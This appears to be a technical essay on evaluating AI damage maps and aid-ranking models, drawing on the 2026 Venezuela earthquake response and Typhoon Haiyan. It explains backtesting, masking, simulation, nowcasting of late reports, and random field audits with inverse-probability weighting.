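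A later Red Cross analysis offers a partial check on the coastal areas. It estimated that about 331,000 people in La Guaira state would need help, and put three parishes, Catia La Mar, Caraballeda and Carayaca, in its worst category, "catastrophic". The first two are also the top two by share destroyed. This is only mild evidence that severe damage was a better guide than the total number of flags, because the Red Cross assessed needs such as health, water and shelter, covered one state, and used secondary data that may have included damage maps. Carayaca is more troubling because the 2 July dataset had no counts for it, though HOT added it later.

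### What the volunteers could check

HOT asked volunteers to review the AI results in MapSwipe, an app for inspecting satellite images, and 600 people took part within four days. The app showed each volunteer a small area that fAIr, Microsoft's map or both had flagged, and the volunteer could mark it "damaged" or "not sure". According to HOT's *Validated damage areas*, HOT accepted an area as confirmed damage if more than half of the volunteers who saw it marked it damaged. Otherwise, the area stayed "uncertain".

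This check can remove false alarms but can't find missed damage, because volunteers saw only areas that at least one of the two AI products had flagged. Suppose 40 of a town's 100 areas are damaged, and the AI flags 30 areas, 20 of them damaged. Volunteers who make no mistakes will accept those 20 and leave the other ten uncertain. Precision rises from 67% to 100%, but recall stays at 50%. If volunteers reject any of the 20 by mistake, recall falls.

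The answers don't give a reliable count of false alarms. There was no button for "undamaged", so "not sure" could mean that a volunteer saw an intact roof or saw only shadow or blur. In the example, the ten uncertain areas might all be false alarms, or some might be damaged places in poor images. HOT can report the share of flagged areas that volunteers accepted, but the remaining share isn't the error rate.

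Volunteers also worked from satellite images, so they were likely to miss the same hidden damage as the AI. HOT left out areas that only the radar product had flagged, because people can't easily confirm a radar signal by eye. That was reasonable for a visual check, but it excluded the only product that might have led volunteers to damage the optical maps had missed.

Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response* acknowledges some of these limits in its lessons: several people can be wrong together, split votes are hard to act on, and remote checks don't give the full picture until someone combines them with field data. Adding a "no damage visible" button and some randomly chosen areas that the AI had not flagged would have taken little effort and made the exercise more informative.

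The order of the checks could also affect aid. In early July, the dataset listed human validation as complete for the town of La Guaira and in progress for Caracas, Catia La Mar and Caraballeda. Validation had not started for Naiguatá, which had the highest share of flagged buildings. An agency that waited for validated maps would have seen La Guaira first only because volunteers had finished there.

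### Who used the maps

UNDP's use of RAPIDA is the best documented. UNDP reports that the results helped the government choose priority municipalities and infrastructure for its recovery plan, and guided where engineering teams went. In early July, UNDP and the government began flying drones over the areas that RAPIDA had ranked highest. The drones provided building-by-building detail of those neighbourhoods, but did not survey places that RAPIDA had wrongly ranked low.

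Microsoft worked even faster. By 26 June it had analysed more than 29,000 buildings in Catia La Mar, according to Pulzo's *Gigante tecnológico usó inteligencia artificial para rescate de desaparecidos en Venezuela* (2026). Its map eventually covered about 72,000 buildings along the coast. Cloud hid 3,000 of them, and the software flagged 8,400 of the rest, or 12%. Robinson and colleagues list WFP, UNDP and OCHA among the recipients of maps from their various disaster responses, but they don't describe an aid decision that the Venezuelan map changed.

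Catholic Relief Services and its local partner, Caritas Venezuela, were among the agencies giving out aid. By 8 July, Catholic Relief Services had supported the distribution of more than 1,800 food kits, 850 family hygiene kits and 400 baby hygiene kits, according to *Catholic leaders, aid workers respond to Venezuela earthquakes* (Christian, 2026). These figures don't show how the agencies chose where to send the kits, so they are not evidence that Microsoft's tool, or any other damage map, directed them.

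The Red Cross describes a process based largely on visits. It selected 42 of 107 temporary shelters for help and sent teams to assess them. With community leaders, it also identified 820 households in need in one priority area and 1,302 in another, Las Marinas. This process finds people a damage map can't show, such as families living outside the official shelters, but it depends on which neighbourhoods the teams visit.

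Nobody appears to have published a building-by-building comparison of the AI maps with the field inspections. Robinson and colleagues give precision and recall for Jamaica and Madagascar but not for Venezuela. The totals can't replace that comparison. Microsoft's map flagged 12% of the buildings visible in its imagery, while inspectors gave a yellow or red tag to 53% of the buildings they inspected. That could mean the map missed much of the damage, or that inspectors mostly went to buildings residents had already reported as unsafe.

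The data needed to check Microsoft's map against the building inspections probably exist. An analyst with the address and tag of each of the 6,907 inspected buildings could look up what the map had shown for the same buildings. The analyst could then calculate the map's precision and recall for those buildings, and see whether it missed more red tags in Caraballeda than in Catia La Mar. To extend the results to the whole coast, the analyst would also need to know how inspectors had chosen where to go.

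UNDP planned for the needs assessment to build on the evidence that RAPIDA and the drones had gathered since June. That saves time, but it makes the finished assessment a weaker test of RAPIDA's ranking, because the two partly rely on the same evidence.

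## Tests that need no new field data

Before inspectors reach the field, an agency can run five tests on a ranking model using only data it already holds or can simulate. Four suit the months between disasters, and the fifth is for the first days and weeks after one. Failing a test is a good reason to distrust the ranking, but passing is weaker evidence that the ranking is sound, because each test can miss some errors.

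Staff should write down the pass mark for each test before they see any results. Otherwise, people who have spent a year on a model will be tempted to accept whatever score it gets.

### Backtesting with only what was known that day

A backtest makes a model look better than it is if the inputs include information that arrived after the decision. For each past disaster, the model should therefore be given the forecasts, maps and reports as they stood on the day of the decision.

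1. Fix the decision day, such as three days before landfall, and discard everything that arrived later.
2. Train the model only on earlier disasters whose losses were already on record by that day.
3. Rank the places in the next disaster and select as many as the budget would have covered.
4. Compare the selection with the losses recorded later, and with the selection from a simple rule such as forecast wind multiplied by population.
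5. Move on to the following disaster and repeat.

The model should not train on any part of the disaster it is tested on, because places in one disaster share a storm, a satellite and a style of building. Shibli, Nascetti and Ban (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment*, measured this effect in damage mapping on two sets of disaster images, xBD and BRIGHT. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the fraction of damaged image tiles and the fraction of undamaged tiles that a classifier gets right, so guessing scores 0.5. When tiles from the same disasters were in both the training and test sets, the average score was 0.807 on xBD and 0.818 on BRIGHT. When whole disasters were held out, the scores fell to 0.638 and 0.568, a loss of more than half of the advantage over guessing on xBD and almost four-fifths on BRIGHT.

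Holding out disasters can also change which model looks best. Dietrich and colleagues found that ChangeMamba, the best model on the usual split of xBD, did poorly on unseen disasters, and a model with less capacity generalised better to them. In the damage-mapping competition that Chen and colleagues ran, even the score of the organisers' starter model fell from 0.184 on familiar disasters to 0.021 on new ones. No team had tuned that model to the leaderboard, so tuning can't fully explain the drop.

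Leaks through dates are harder to spot. In a walk-forward test, Moss and colleagues trained their cyclone model only on earlier storms, but its predictors included population figures for 2020 and a settlement map for 2025, even for cyclones in the early 2000s. The team also chose some of the model's settings using 50 events from the same disaster records. These leaks are probably small because most towns change slowly, but a town that emptied after a cyclone would already look empty when the model was tested on that cyclone. Using a storm's final track instead of its forecast is a larger leak. In the team's comparison, the high-wind areas from the two differed by about 46% on average.

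A reasonable pass mark is that the model finds more of the places that were hit than the simple rule does in nearly every held-out disaster. If the two were equally good, the model would still have a 17% chance of winning in at least seven disasters out of ten, so seven wins are weak evidence. Its chance of winning in at least nine would be only 1%, which makes nine wins strong evidence. Staff also have to count each storm as one disaster, even if it appears in several records. The 26 records in Moss and colleagues' forecast test came from only 19 storms. Typhoon Nepartak, for example, has separate records for the Philippines, Taiwan and China.

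A backtest relies on the recorded data, so it can't detect harm missing from the register or show that the label was a good choice.

### Rebuilding the ranking from data coverage alone

To find out whether a model mainly ranks places by how well they are recorded, analysts can try to reproduce its ranking without poverty data or any information about the disaster, such as wind, rain or damage. They train a small model to predict the ranking using only the number of reports each place sent in past disasters, the share of its area with usable satellite images, and its phone coverage. They then apply the small model to places it hasn't seen and count how many of the funded places it picks.

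Suppose there are 100 districts and money for 20. A random list of 20 would share four districts with the real list on average, so it would be a warning if the coverage-only list shared 15.

A ranking that closely matches the coverage-only list may still be correct, because harm and coverage can go together. Cities have good phone signal and also more people in danger. A coast that storms hit every year has many reports because it is dangerous.

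Shibli and colleagues ran a similar test on damage classifiers, and their results show that a match is hard to interpret. The table gives balanced accuracy on disasters held out of training.

| Information given to the classifier | xBD | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| Images from before and after | 0.638 | 0.568 |
| Image from before only | 0.577 | 0.571 |
| Number of buildings in the tile | 0.629 | 0.653 |
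| Hazard type, sensor, image source and pixel size | 0.498 | 0.500 |

An image from before a disaster can't show any damage, yet on BRIGHT it was as useful as the before and after images together. The number of buildings in a tile was even more useful. There is an innocent reason for this, which is that a tile counted as damaged if it had at least one damaged building. If every building has a 2% chance of damage, a tile with ten buildings has an 18% chance of containing a damaged one, and a tile with 100 has an 87% chance. Shibli and colleagues note that these scores measure what information is available, not what the image classifier relies on.

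A relief agency can also pair districts that have similar wind, population and housing but different coverage. If coverage has no influence, the better-covered district should rank higher in about half of the pairs. With 40 independent pairs, a count from 14 to 26 is compatible with chance, so the agency can treat that range as a pass. A count of 32 would be hard to explain by real harm, because remote districts often have weaker houses and fewer clinics and would probably suffer more from the same wind.

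This test checks only the kinds of coverage that analysts thought to include. For example, using road density as a predictor might lead a model to favour districts close to an aid office, and analysts might not detect this from phone signal and image coverage.

### Masking the records of well-recorded places

Masking measures how far a place would fall in the ranking if its records were as poor as a neglected district's. It requires a group of well-recorded places and a description of the gaps in poorly recorded ones.

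1. Rank all the places using the full data.
2. Choose a well-recorded place and delete its data in the pattern of a poorly recorded one, including past reports, images and phone data.
3. Retrain the model if the deleted data were part of its training, and rank the places again.
4. Repeat with many places and many patterns, and record how far each place falls and whether it loses its funding.

Suppose a model predicts from the wind that a storm will destroy 600 houses in a town. It scores the town by averaging this prediction with the mean recorded loss from the town's last four storms, which destroyed 200, 400, 600 and 800 houses. The agency funds places that score at least 450. A typical remote district is missing three of its four past reports, so analysts delete three of the town's reports.

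| Reports deleted | Mean past loss | Score | Funded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 550 | Yes |
| Three at random, treated as missing | 500 on average | 550 on average | Three times in four |
| The three largest, treated as missing | 200 | 400 | No |
| The three largest, stored as zeros | 50 | 325 | No |

Every row uses the same storm and town. Deleting reports at random makes the model look fairly robust. If the reports missing from remote districts are mostly about their worst storms, analysts have to delete the reports of the largest losses to get a realistic answer.

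The pass mark depends on how many mistakes the agency will accept. For example, the agency might require that no more than one in ten funded places loses its funding when masked. If the model fails, the agency can use the size of the fall to set a rule for the next disaster. If masked places typically drop 15 positions, the rule could be to review any poorly recorded district up to 15 positions below the cut-off.

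No one appears to have published this exact test for a disaster-aid ranking. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) comes closest, but it hides later reports instead of copying the gaps of badly recorded areas. After Hurricane Ida struck New York in 2021, residents reported flooded streets to the city. The model used only the reports from roughly the first four hours, which came from 8% of the city's 2,221 census tracts, to predict which tracts would report over the following week. It ranked a tract that later reported above one that didn't about 68% of the time. Two methods that used reports from neighbouring tracts without allowing for under-reporting did so 63% and 65% of the time.

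Masking can only start from places that have good records, and these may differ from neglected places in other ways. If houses in the mountains are mud brick and those in the masked towns are concrete, the test will miss errors that come from the mud brick.

### Simulating disasters with a known answer

In a simulation, analysts know the correct ranking because they set the rules for how much harm each place suffers and how much of it people report. They start with a real map of population, housing and roads. The software applies the rules to generate the harm, hides the unreported part, and gives the model only the rest. Analysts compare the model's ranking with the correct one, repeat the process several hundred times, and then make the gaps in reporting larger.

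Agostini and colleagues did this for floods on New York's real map. In their simulation, a tract is more likely to flood if its neighbours do. Give each flooded neighbour a value of +1 and each dry one −1, and let S be the sum. The chance that the tract floods is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2(θ₀ + θ₁S)))

where θ₀ sets how common floods are and θ₁ how strongly they cluster. Take θ₁ = 0.15, the researchers' estimate for Ida, and suppose θ₀ is −0.3. A tract with six flooded neighbours then has a 77% chance of flooding, and one with six dry neighbours has an 8% chance.

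The model also has to account for missing reports. Suppose the tract with six flooded neighbours sends no report. If residents there report 90% of floods, the chance that it flooded falls from 77% to 25%. If they report only 50%, the chance falls only to 62%, and the tract remains a strong candidate for inspection.

The researchers ran 500 simulations in which reporting rates depended on who lived in each tract. They scored the methods only on tracts without reports, since every method treats a tract with a report as flooded. The model that let reporting rates vary put a flooded tract above a dry one 64% of the time. A version that assumed one rate for the whole city did so 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from chance.

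On the real reports after Ida, however, those two versions both scored 68%. One likely reason is that the real test could only check which tracts later sent a report. A flooded tract that sent no report all week counted as dry, so a model got no credit for finding it. The simulation could give that credit because the researchers knew where the floods were. The real floods may also have behaved differently from the simulated ones. The researchers generated the simulated floods with the same equations that the winning model uses, which gave it an advantage it won't have in practice.

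An agency should therefore also simulate disasters that break the model's assumptions, for example by cutting off reports wherever harm is greatest. The model passes if it recovers the true ranking almost perfectly when reporting is complete, and still ranks communities better than raw report counts do when the reporting gaps are realistic. The agency can base those gaps on the duplicate reports that Liu and colleagues used to estimate local reporting rates, or on Agostini and colleagues' estimates, which ranged from about 10% to 90% across New York.

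Work on aid triggers is at an earlier stage. The University of Twente's *Evaluating and optimizing Impact-based Forecasting models* proposes a student project that would generate synthetic hazards where records are sparse and count how often a trigger fires at different thresholds. The project might use Philippine cyclones. This would test the threshold, but testing a ranking would also require simulated reporting gaps.

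The simulation can't test how the model handles events the analysts didn't think to include, such as a landslide that blocks a valley for a month.

### Correcting early counts for late reports

Early counts favour places that report quickly. Epidemiologists have the same problem, because the most recent days of an outbreak look mild until laboratories and hospitals send their remaining reports. They use nowcasting, which estimates the present total from incomplete reports and past delays.

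Analysts start with a file of dated reports from past disasters. For each district, they calculate what share of the final number of reports had arrived by a given day, then divide the current count by that share to estimate the final total. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same step for disease cases. If four cases have been reported by a point when 40% have usually arrived, the estimated total is ten.

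Suppose that a week after a flood, a well-connected district has sent 400 reports of destroyed houses and a remote one has sent 300.

| | Connected district | Remote district |
|---|---|---|
| Reports after one week | 400 | 300 |
| Usual share by then | 40% | 20% |
| Expected total | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The remote district moves from second place to first. The correction has to use each district's own delays. If analysts applied 40% to both, the remote district would get an expected total of 750 and stay second. When Johnson and colleagues applied the national delay pattern to each age group in German COVID-19 hospital data, the error score rose by 14% overall but more than doubled for children under five. Reports for those children arrived faster than average, so the national pattern made the estimates too high.

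The correction also assumes that this disaster's delays resemble past ones. If aid workers bring satellite phones to the remote district and 35% of its reports arrive in the first week, its true total is about 860 and it should rank second. If the flood destroys its only bridge and just 10% arrive, the total is 3,000, twice the estimate. With 300 first-week reports against the connected district's 400, the remote district should rank first as long as the share of its reports that arrive in the first week is less than three-quarters of the connected district's share. In past floods it was half. If both districts' shares are half their usual size, the estimated totals are too low but the ranking is still correct.

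Reporting delays can change quickly even without a flood. *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases* describes how the share of COVID-19 deaths reported within two days varied between English regions and changed substantially in some of them within 14 days. According to *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria*, ignoring such changes can severely bias the estimate. A disaster is an unexpected disruption, which CDC's *Practical Modeling Concepts for Public Health Video 4* (2026) describes as harder to adjust for than weekends and holidays.

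Epidemiologists also have the advantage of new cases every day, so they can keep re-estimating the delays from the last few weeks. A flood happens once, and an agency can't know what share of the reports had arrived by day seven until nearly all of them are in. It has to estimate the delays from past floods, perhaps only two or three per district.

Earthquake researchers deal with this by starting from past delays and adjusting them as reports arrive. The US Geological Survey's PAGER system estimates deaths and economic losses within about 30 minutes of an earthquake. Noh, Jaiswal and colleagues (2021), in *An efficient Bayesian framework for updating PAGER loss estimates*, added early, incomplete death reports to its estimates for three earthquakes and got the alert to the correct level within the first day. Wang, Engler and colleagues (2023), in *Near-real-time Earthquake-induced Fatality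 Estimation using Crowdsourced Data and Large-Language Models*, describe the curve behind the method:

N(t) = N∞(1 − exp(−αt))

Here N(t) is the number of deaths reported by day t, N∞ is the final toll and α is the speed of reporting. Suppose officials have reported 1,000 deaths by day two. If α is 0.5 per day, 63% of the deaths have been reported and the final toll will be about 1,600. If α is 0.2, only 33% have been reported and the toll will be about 3,000. Early on, the data fit both curves equally well, so the estimate depends heavily on past earthquakes.

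Wang and colleagues also used a language model to extract death counts from social media posts. After the 2022 earthquake in Luding, China, the model found the toll of 66 at 15.6 hours, while a person searching the news found it at 29.6 hours. The person was up to an hour faster for three of the lower counts. *Estimating the final fatalities using early reported death count* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) projected the toll of the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey and revised it as reports came in. All of this work estimates a total for a whole earthquake, but a ranking needs a separate delay curve for each district, which takes far more data.

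Before using the correction, an agency should replay it on past disasters. It passes if the corrected order after one week matches the final order more often than the raw order does, and if the uncertainty ranges contain the final count about as often as they are supposed to. In Johnson and colleagues' German test, the 95% ranges contained the final count 96% of the time. If the ranges for two districts overlap widely, the agency should treat the districts as tied.

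The correction accounts for reports that arrive late, but not for those that never arrive. "Usually 20% by then" means 20% of the reports that eventually arrive. If half of the families in the remote district never report, the expected total should be 3,000 destroyed houses, but nobody could tell that from a file of past delays.

### Harm that no source has recorded

Even deaths can go unrecorded. Srikanth and Petley point out that a death in a remote community with little media coverage may never enter an international database, while one in a major city may produce dozens of independent reports. Death tolls can be uncertain even when reporters cover a disaster. After the landslide in Papua New Guinea in May 2024, news reports of the number of people killed or buried ranged from 200 to more than 2,000.

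Suppose a disaster buries a hamlet that is on no building map and has no phone signal, cloud hides it from optical satellites, and no one sends a report. A backtest on the register would count the hamlet as a place without losses. The coverage-only model would correctly show that it has no coverage, but not whether anyone there was hurt. There would be no records to mask, a simulation could add only invented harm, and a nowcast can't correct a count of zero. A ranking model could pass all five tests and still put the hamlet at the bottom of the list.

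## Checking the ranking with a small field sample

To find harm that no source has recorded, someone has to visit places that seem unharmed. An agency can't visit all of them, but it can send teams to an audit sample chosen by a known random rule. Even with a fairly small sample, the agency can estimate how many badly hit places the ranking missed and check whether it misses more of them where records are poor.

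### Why visits to the top of the list don't reveal misses

Suppose an agency ranks 1,000 villages, funds the top 100 and inspects only those. The teams find severe damage in 80 of them, so precision is 80%. Recall also depends on the 900 villages that nobody visited, so the agency can't calculate it from these inspections. If 2% of those 900 have severe damage, the ranking missed 18 and its recall is 82%. If 20% do, it missed 180 and its recall is 31%.

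This is the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, but *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a medical version, verification bias, back to at least 1983. Estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors give the definitive examination only to selected patients. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether that person will skip trial. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the version closest to relief work, where an outcome becomes visible only if the model's own score passes a threshold. An agency that retrains its model on such outcomes ends up in the inspection loop described earlier.

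Statistical corrections need assumptions that the agency can't test. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that, without such assumptions, selectively labelled data can't determine a model's average error. One common assumption is that an unvisited village resembles visited villages with the same recorded features. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that this fails if past choices of which villages to visit also depended on unrecorded information. If inspectors went to a village because its mayor phoned for help, it may be worse off than an unvisited village with the same recorded features.

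De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything that influenced the choice of where to inspect. For example, if teams follow a strict cut-off and go only to villages with predicted damage above 30%, no inspected village can represent those predicted at 10%.

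### Weighting each visit by its chance

With an audit sample, staff set the chance of each visit themselves, so they don't have to guess how the choice was made. They can then estimate a total for all the villages, such as the number with severe damage, by inverse-probability weighting:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ ÷ πᵢ, summed over the inspected villages

Here yᵢ is what the inspectors found in village i, and πᵢ is that village's chance of being drawn. A village with a 1 in 20 chance counts as 20 villages. The estimate from any single draw can be too high or too low, but it is right on average as long as every village has some chance of being drawn.

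Suppose the agency inspects all of its top 100 villages and a random 45 of the other 900.

| | Top 100 | Other 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a visit | 100% | 5% |
| Villages inspected | 100 | 45 |
| Severe damage found | 80 | 4 |
| Each counts for | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated severe villages | 80 | 80 |

The ranking found about 80 of 160 severely damaged villages, so its recall is about 50%. The weighted estimate is that 16% of all villages have severe damage. Without the weights, the estimate would be 58%, because 84 of the 145 inspected villages have severe damage. The recall estimate is still rough because it depends on four villages, and recall could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 78%. Even so, the 45 visits are enough to rule out the claim that the ranking finds nearly every severely damaged village.

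### Adding the model's predictions

The model can make a small sample go further, even if nobody trusts it. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the average prediction everywhere and adds the average error in the sample. *PERRY* (2025) gives the formula:

estimated mean = (1/N) Σⱼ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

The first sum covers the predictions f(X) for all N villages. The second covers the n inspected villages, where Y is the damage the inspectors found. A positive error means the model predicted too little damage.

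Suppose the model predicts that a flood destroyed an average of 12% of houses across 1,000 villages. Of these villages, 750 have good past records and images (data-rich) and 250 don't (data-poor). Inspectors visit 75 data-rich and 25 data-poor villages, chosen at random within each group. On average, they find damage 1 percentage point higher than predicted in the data-rich villages and 9 points higher in the data-poor ones. The errors have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 10 points in each group.

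corrected mean = 12 + 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 15%

standard error = √(0.75² × 10²/75 + 0.25² × 10²/25) = 1 point

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the mean is 15%, give or take 2 points. For the data-poor villages alone, the standard error is 10/√25, or 2 points, so the model's shortfall there is 9 points, give or take 4.

An agency could use this model to decide how many tents to buy, as long as it ordered about a quarter more than the model suggests. The model is not good enough for deciding where to send the tents, because its predictions for data-poor villages are about 8 points too low relative to those for data-rich ones. If it predicts 26% for a data-rich village and 20% for a data-poor one, the corrected figures are 27% and 29%, which reverses their ranking.

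Adding 9 points to every data-poor village corrects the order between the groups on average, but not the order within a group. If the errors follow a bell curve, nearly one in five data-poor villages lost fewer houses than the model predicted, and the correction makes those estimates worse. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives an interval for places with one particular profile instead of a whole population. The method would still need inspected villages that resemble that profile.

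*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method's interval remains valid even when the model predicts poorly, although poor predictions don't narrow it. A common refinement multiplies each prediction by a tuning weight, which analysts can set close to zero if the model is useless. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable weight guarantees an estimate at least as precise as one from the visits alone.

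*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a good model reduces the number of visits needed by roughly R², the share of the variation in damage that the model explains. If damage varies between villages with a spread of 20 points and the model's errors have a spread of 10, R² is 75%. The 100 visits in the example are then about as informative as 400 visits without a model.

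As in a backtest, the model must not be tested on places it was trained on, so staff should freeze its predictions before the field teams leave.

### When the teams find no severe damage

An audit that finds no severe damage doesn't rule it out in the villages staff didn't visit. Suppose staff visit 60 low-ranked villages chosen at random and find no severe damage. If a share p of all low-ranked villages had severe damage, the chance of finding none in 60 visits would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. This chance is 5% when p = 4.9%, so up to about 5% of low-ranked villages could still have severe damage. With 900 low-ranked villages, that is about 45.

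The rule of three is a shortcut that puts the upper limit at 3/n after n visits with no cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. To bring the limit to 1%, an agency would need about 300 visits with no severe cases.

The limit also applies only to the group staff sampled from. If only 15 of the 60 villages were data-poor, up to 18% of low-ranked data-poor villages could still be severe. If staff visited 60 villages along the main road and found none severe, that would set no limit for villages away from the road.

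### Dividing the visits between groups

The best split depends on what the agency wants to learn. For estimating the overall mean, the standard method is Neyman allocation, which gives each group visits in proportion to its number of villages times its spread. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) shows that when analysts use predictions, the relevant spread is that of the model's errors. In the example, both groups have the same spread, so the rule gives 75 and 25 visits. If the spread were 20 points in the data-poor villages, it would give 60 and 40.

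But to check a ranking, the agency mainly needs to compare the groups. The table shows the 95% margins for 100 visits when the spread is 10 points in both groups.

| Data-rich and data-poor visits | Overall mean | Data-poor error | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 and 25 | ±2.0 | ±3.9 | ±4.5 |
| 50 and 50 | ±2.2 | ±2.8 | ±3.9 |
| 25 and 75 | ±3.0 | ±2.3 | ±4.5 |

An even split is the best choice here because it gives a clearly better estimate for the data-poor villages and leaves the estimate of the overall mean almost as precise. Analysts then have to average each group separately and weight the data-poor result by 0.25 and the other by 0.75, because a data-poor village is three times as likely to be visited as any other village. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) tested this kind of separate correction for each group in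 simulations and found narrower intervals than with a single correction for all groups.

Nobody knows the spreads in advance, and *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) warns that Neyman allocation based on poor guesses can do substantially worse than a proportional split. *TS-Neyman* (2026) estimates the spreads as results arrive. One more visit to a group with N villages, spread S and n visits so far reduces the uncertainty by an amount proportional to N²S²/[n(n + 1)]. Suppose teams have split 100 visits in proportion to group size, with 75 to data-rich villages and 25 to data-poor ones, and the spreads turn out to be 10 and 20. The next visit then reduces the uncertainty nearly four times as much if it goes to a data-poor village.

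### Choosing the next village as results come in

Staff may also want to choose individual villages as they learn more, for example by going where the model is least certain. If they average what they find, the result will be biased towards the kinds of village they favoured. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, showed how to visit uncertain cases more often and still get valid confidence intervals. When their method updates the model during sampling, it works through a list in a fixed order and can't return to a case it has skipped.

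In October 2026, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, removed that restriction. For an agency, their procedure would work as follows.

1. Give every unvisited village some chance of being next. Wu and colleagues spread half of the chance evenly and the other half in proportion to the model's uncertainty.
2. Record the chances, draw one village and inspect it.
3. Compare the finding with the prediction made before the visit, and divide the error by the village's chance.
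4. Update the model if useful, draw again, and average the estimates from all the rounds.

A village with twice the usual chance of being visited counts half as much in step 3, which removes the bias. Updating the model is safe because each error is measured against a prediction made before the village was visited.

Wu and colleagues compared methods on eight datasets, including one where a model trained on Californian incomes was applied in Puerto Rico. Their own method was more efficient than the fixed-order method in the vast majority of settings, but it failed badly on rare cases. In a set of 142,404 card payments, only 223 were fraudulent. With 2.5% of the payments checked, their method's intervals should have contained the true fraud rate 95% of the time but did so only 65% of the time. The figures were 82% and 63% for two other methods that used the model to choose cases, and 92% for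 uniform random sampling.

Wu and colleagues suspect that confident mistakes made this worse, because the model gave 39 of the frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraud, so the methods seldom checked them. For the same reason, sampling where the model is uncertain is a poor way for a relief agency to find a few wrecked villages that its model rates as safe.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) shows that adaptive sampling produces noisy estimates when a model's uncertainty estimates are wrong, and proposes a safer version. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same weakness by learning a smoother rule for choosing cases. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found that the apparent benefit of adaptive sampling depended on whether it was compared with a plain random sample or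 with a random sample spread across groups with similar scores. Most agencies should therefore start with fixed random samples within groups, because they are easier to run with paper maps and a few vehicles, and much of the benefit comes from the grouping.

### Villages the teams can't reach

Any random sample of villages will include some that floods or landslides have cut off. A survey team that replaces one of these with the next village along the road is assuming that the two suffered equally, which is least likely when damage closed the road.

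An agency can calculate bounds instead. Suppose teams reach 20 of the 25 data-poor villages and find an average error of +9 points. The model predicted 10% damage in each of the other five. If those villages lost no houses, their error is −10 points, and if they lost every house, it is +90. The average error for all 25 is therefore between (20 × 9 − 5 × 10)/25 and (20 × 9 + 5 × 90)/25, or about +5 to +25 points. The corrected mean for the 1,000 villages is between 14% and 19%, before allowing for sampling error.

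Bounds this wide can still be useful, because even in the best case, the model underestimated damage in this sample by more in the data-poor villages than in the data-rich ones. Partial information narrows the bounds. If a satellite image shows at least half the roofs standing in each of the five villages, the upper bound falls from +25 to +15. If a helicopter can reach only two of the five, staff should choose the two at random and count each as 2.5 villages.

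A model can supply a best guess within the bounds. Loos, Levitt and colleagues (2022), in *Efficacy of damage data integration*, simulated teams that could reach only one small part of the area hit by the 2010 Haiti earthquake. Using only the teams' findings to estimate damage in the rest of the area always underestimated the average damage. Combining those findings with maps of shaking and other damage estimates worked much better, though a random sample from the whole area still gave lower errors. The approach assumes that the link between shaking and damage is the same in places nobody reached.

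Phone surveys reach cut-off places quickly but tend to miss the families who lost most. Suppose a flood destroyed 400 of the 1,000 homes in a village, and 25% of the families who lost their homes answer the phone, compared with 75% of the others. The survey would reach 100 families who lost their homes and 450 who didn't, so it would estimate that 18% of homes were destroyed when the true share is 40%. Weighting the answers by age or district won't fix this, because losing a home itself made people less likely to answer.

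The 450 households that didn't answer should stay in the calculation. Without more information about them, the share of homes destroyed could be anywhere from 10% to 55%. If a team visits a random 45 of those households and finds 30 homes destroyed, each counts for ten. Adding those 300 to the 100 already reported gives an estimate of 400 destroyed homes. A village where unusually few people answer is also worth visiting early.

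### Surveys after real disasters

The closest real example is a check of building damage after Typhoon Haiyan, which struck the Philippines in November 2013. Volunteers had graded the damage from satellite images, and the American Red Cross and REACH, an initiative of two charities and the UN's satellite programme, checked the grades on the ground. IMPACT Initiatives' *Groundtruthing Open Street Map Building Damage Assessment* (2014) describes how local university students graded 1,340 buildings in randomly placed clusters across six municipalities, using maps that didn't show the volunteers' grades. The fieldwork began 20 days after the typhoon, and the final report came out in April 2014.

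Only 36% of the volunteers' grades were right. More importantly for a ranking, half of the buildings they marked undamaged had major damage or were destroyed. The 2026 check in Venezuela could not have found such errors, because volunteers reviewed only areas that AI had flagged. The volunteers also marked too many buildings as destroyed, mostly in Tacloban, the city with the most media coverage. In Carles, which nobody mapped until the researchers asked, the volunteers did not overestimate damage.

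Because the students surveyed everything in each cluster, they also found buildings that the map lacked. The American Red Cross's *Typhoon Haiyan (Yolanda) Interim Report* counts 374 of these, or 19.8% of the structures covered, and notes that the small shelters of poorer families often went unrecorded. Auditors can find hamlets missing from the model's list if they sample map squares and inspect everything inside them, but not if they sample villages from the list itself.

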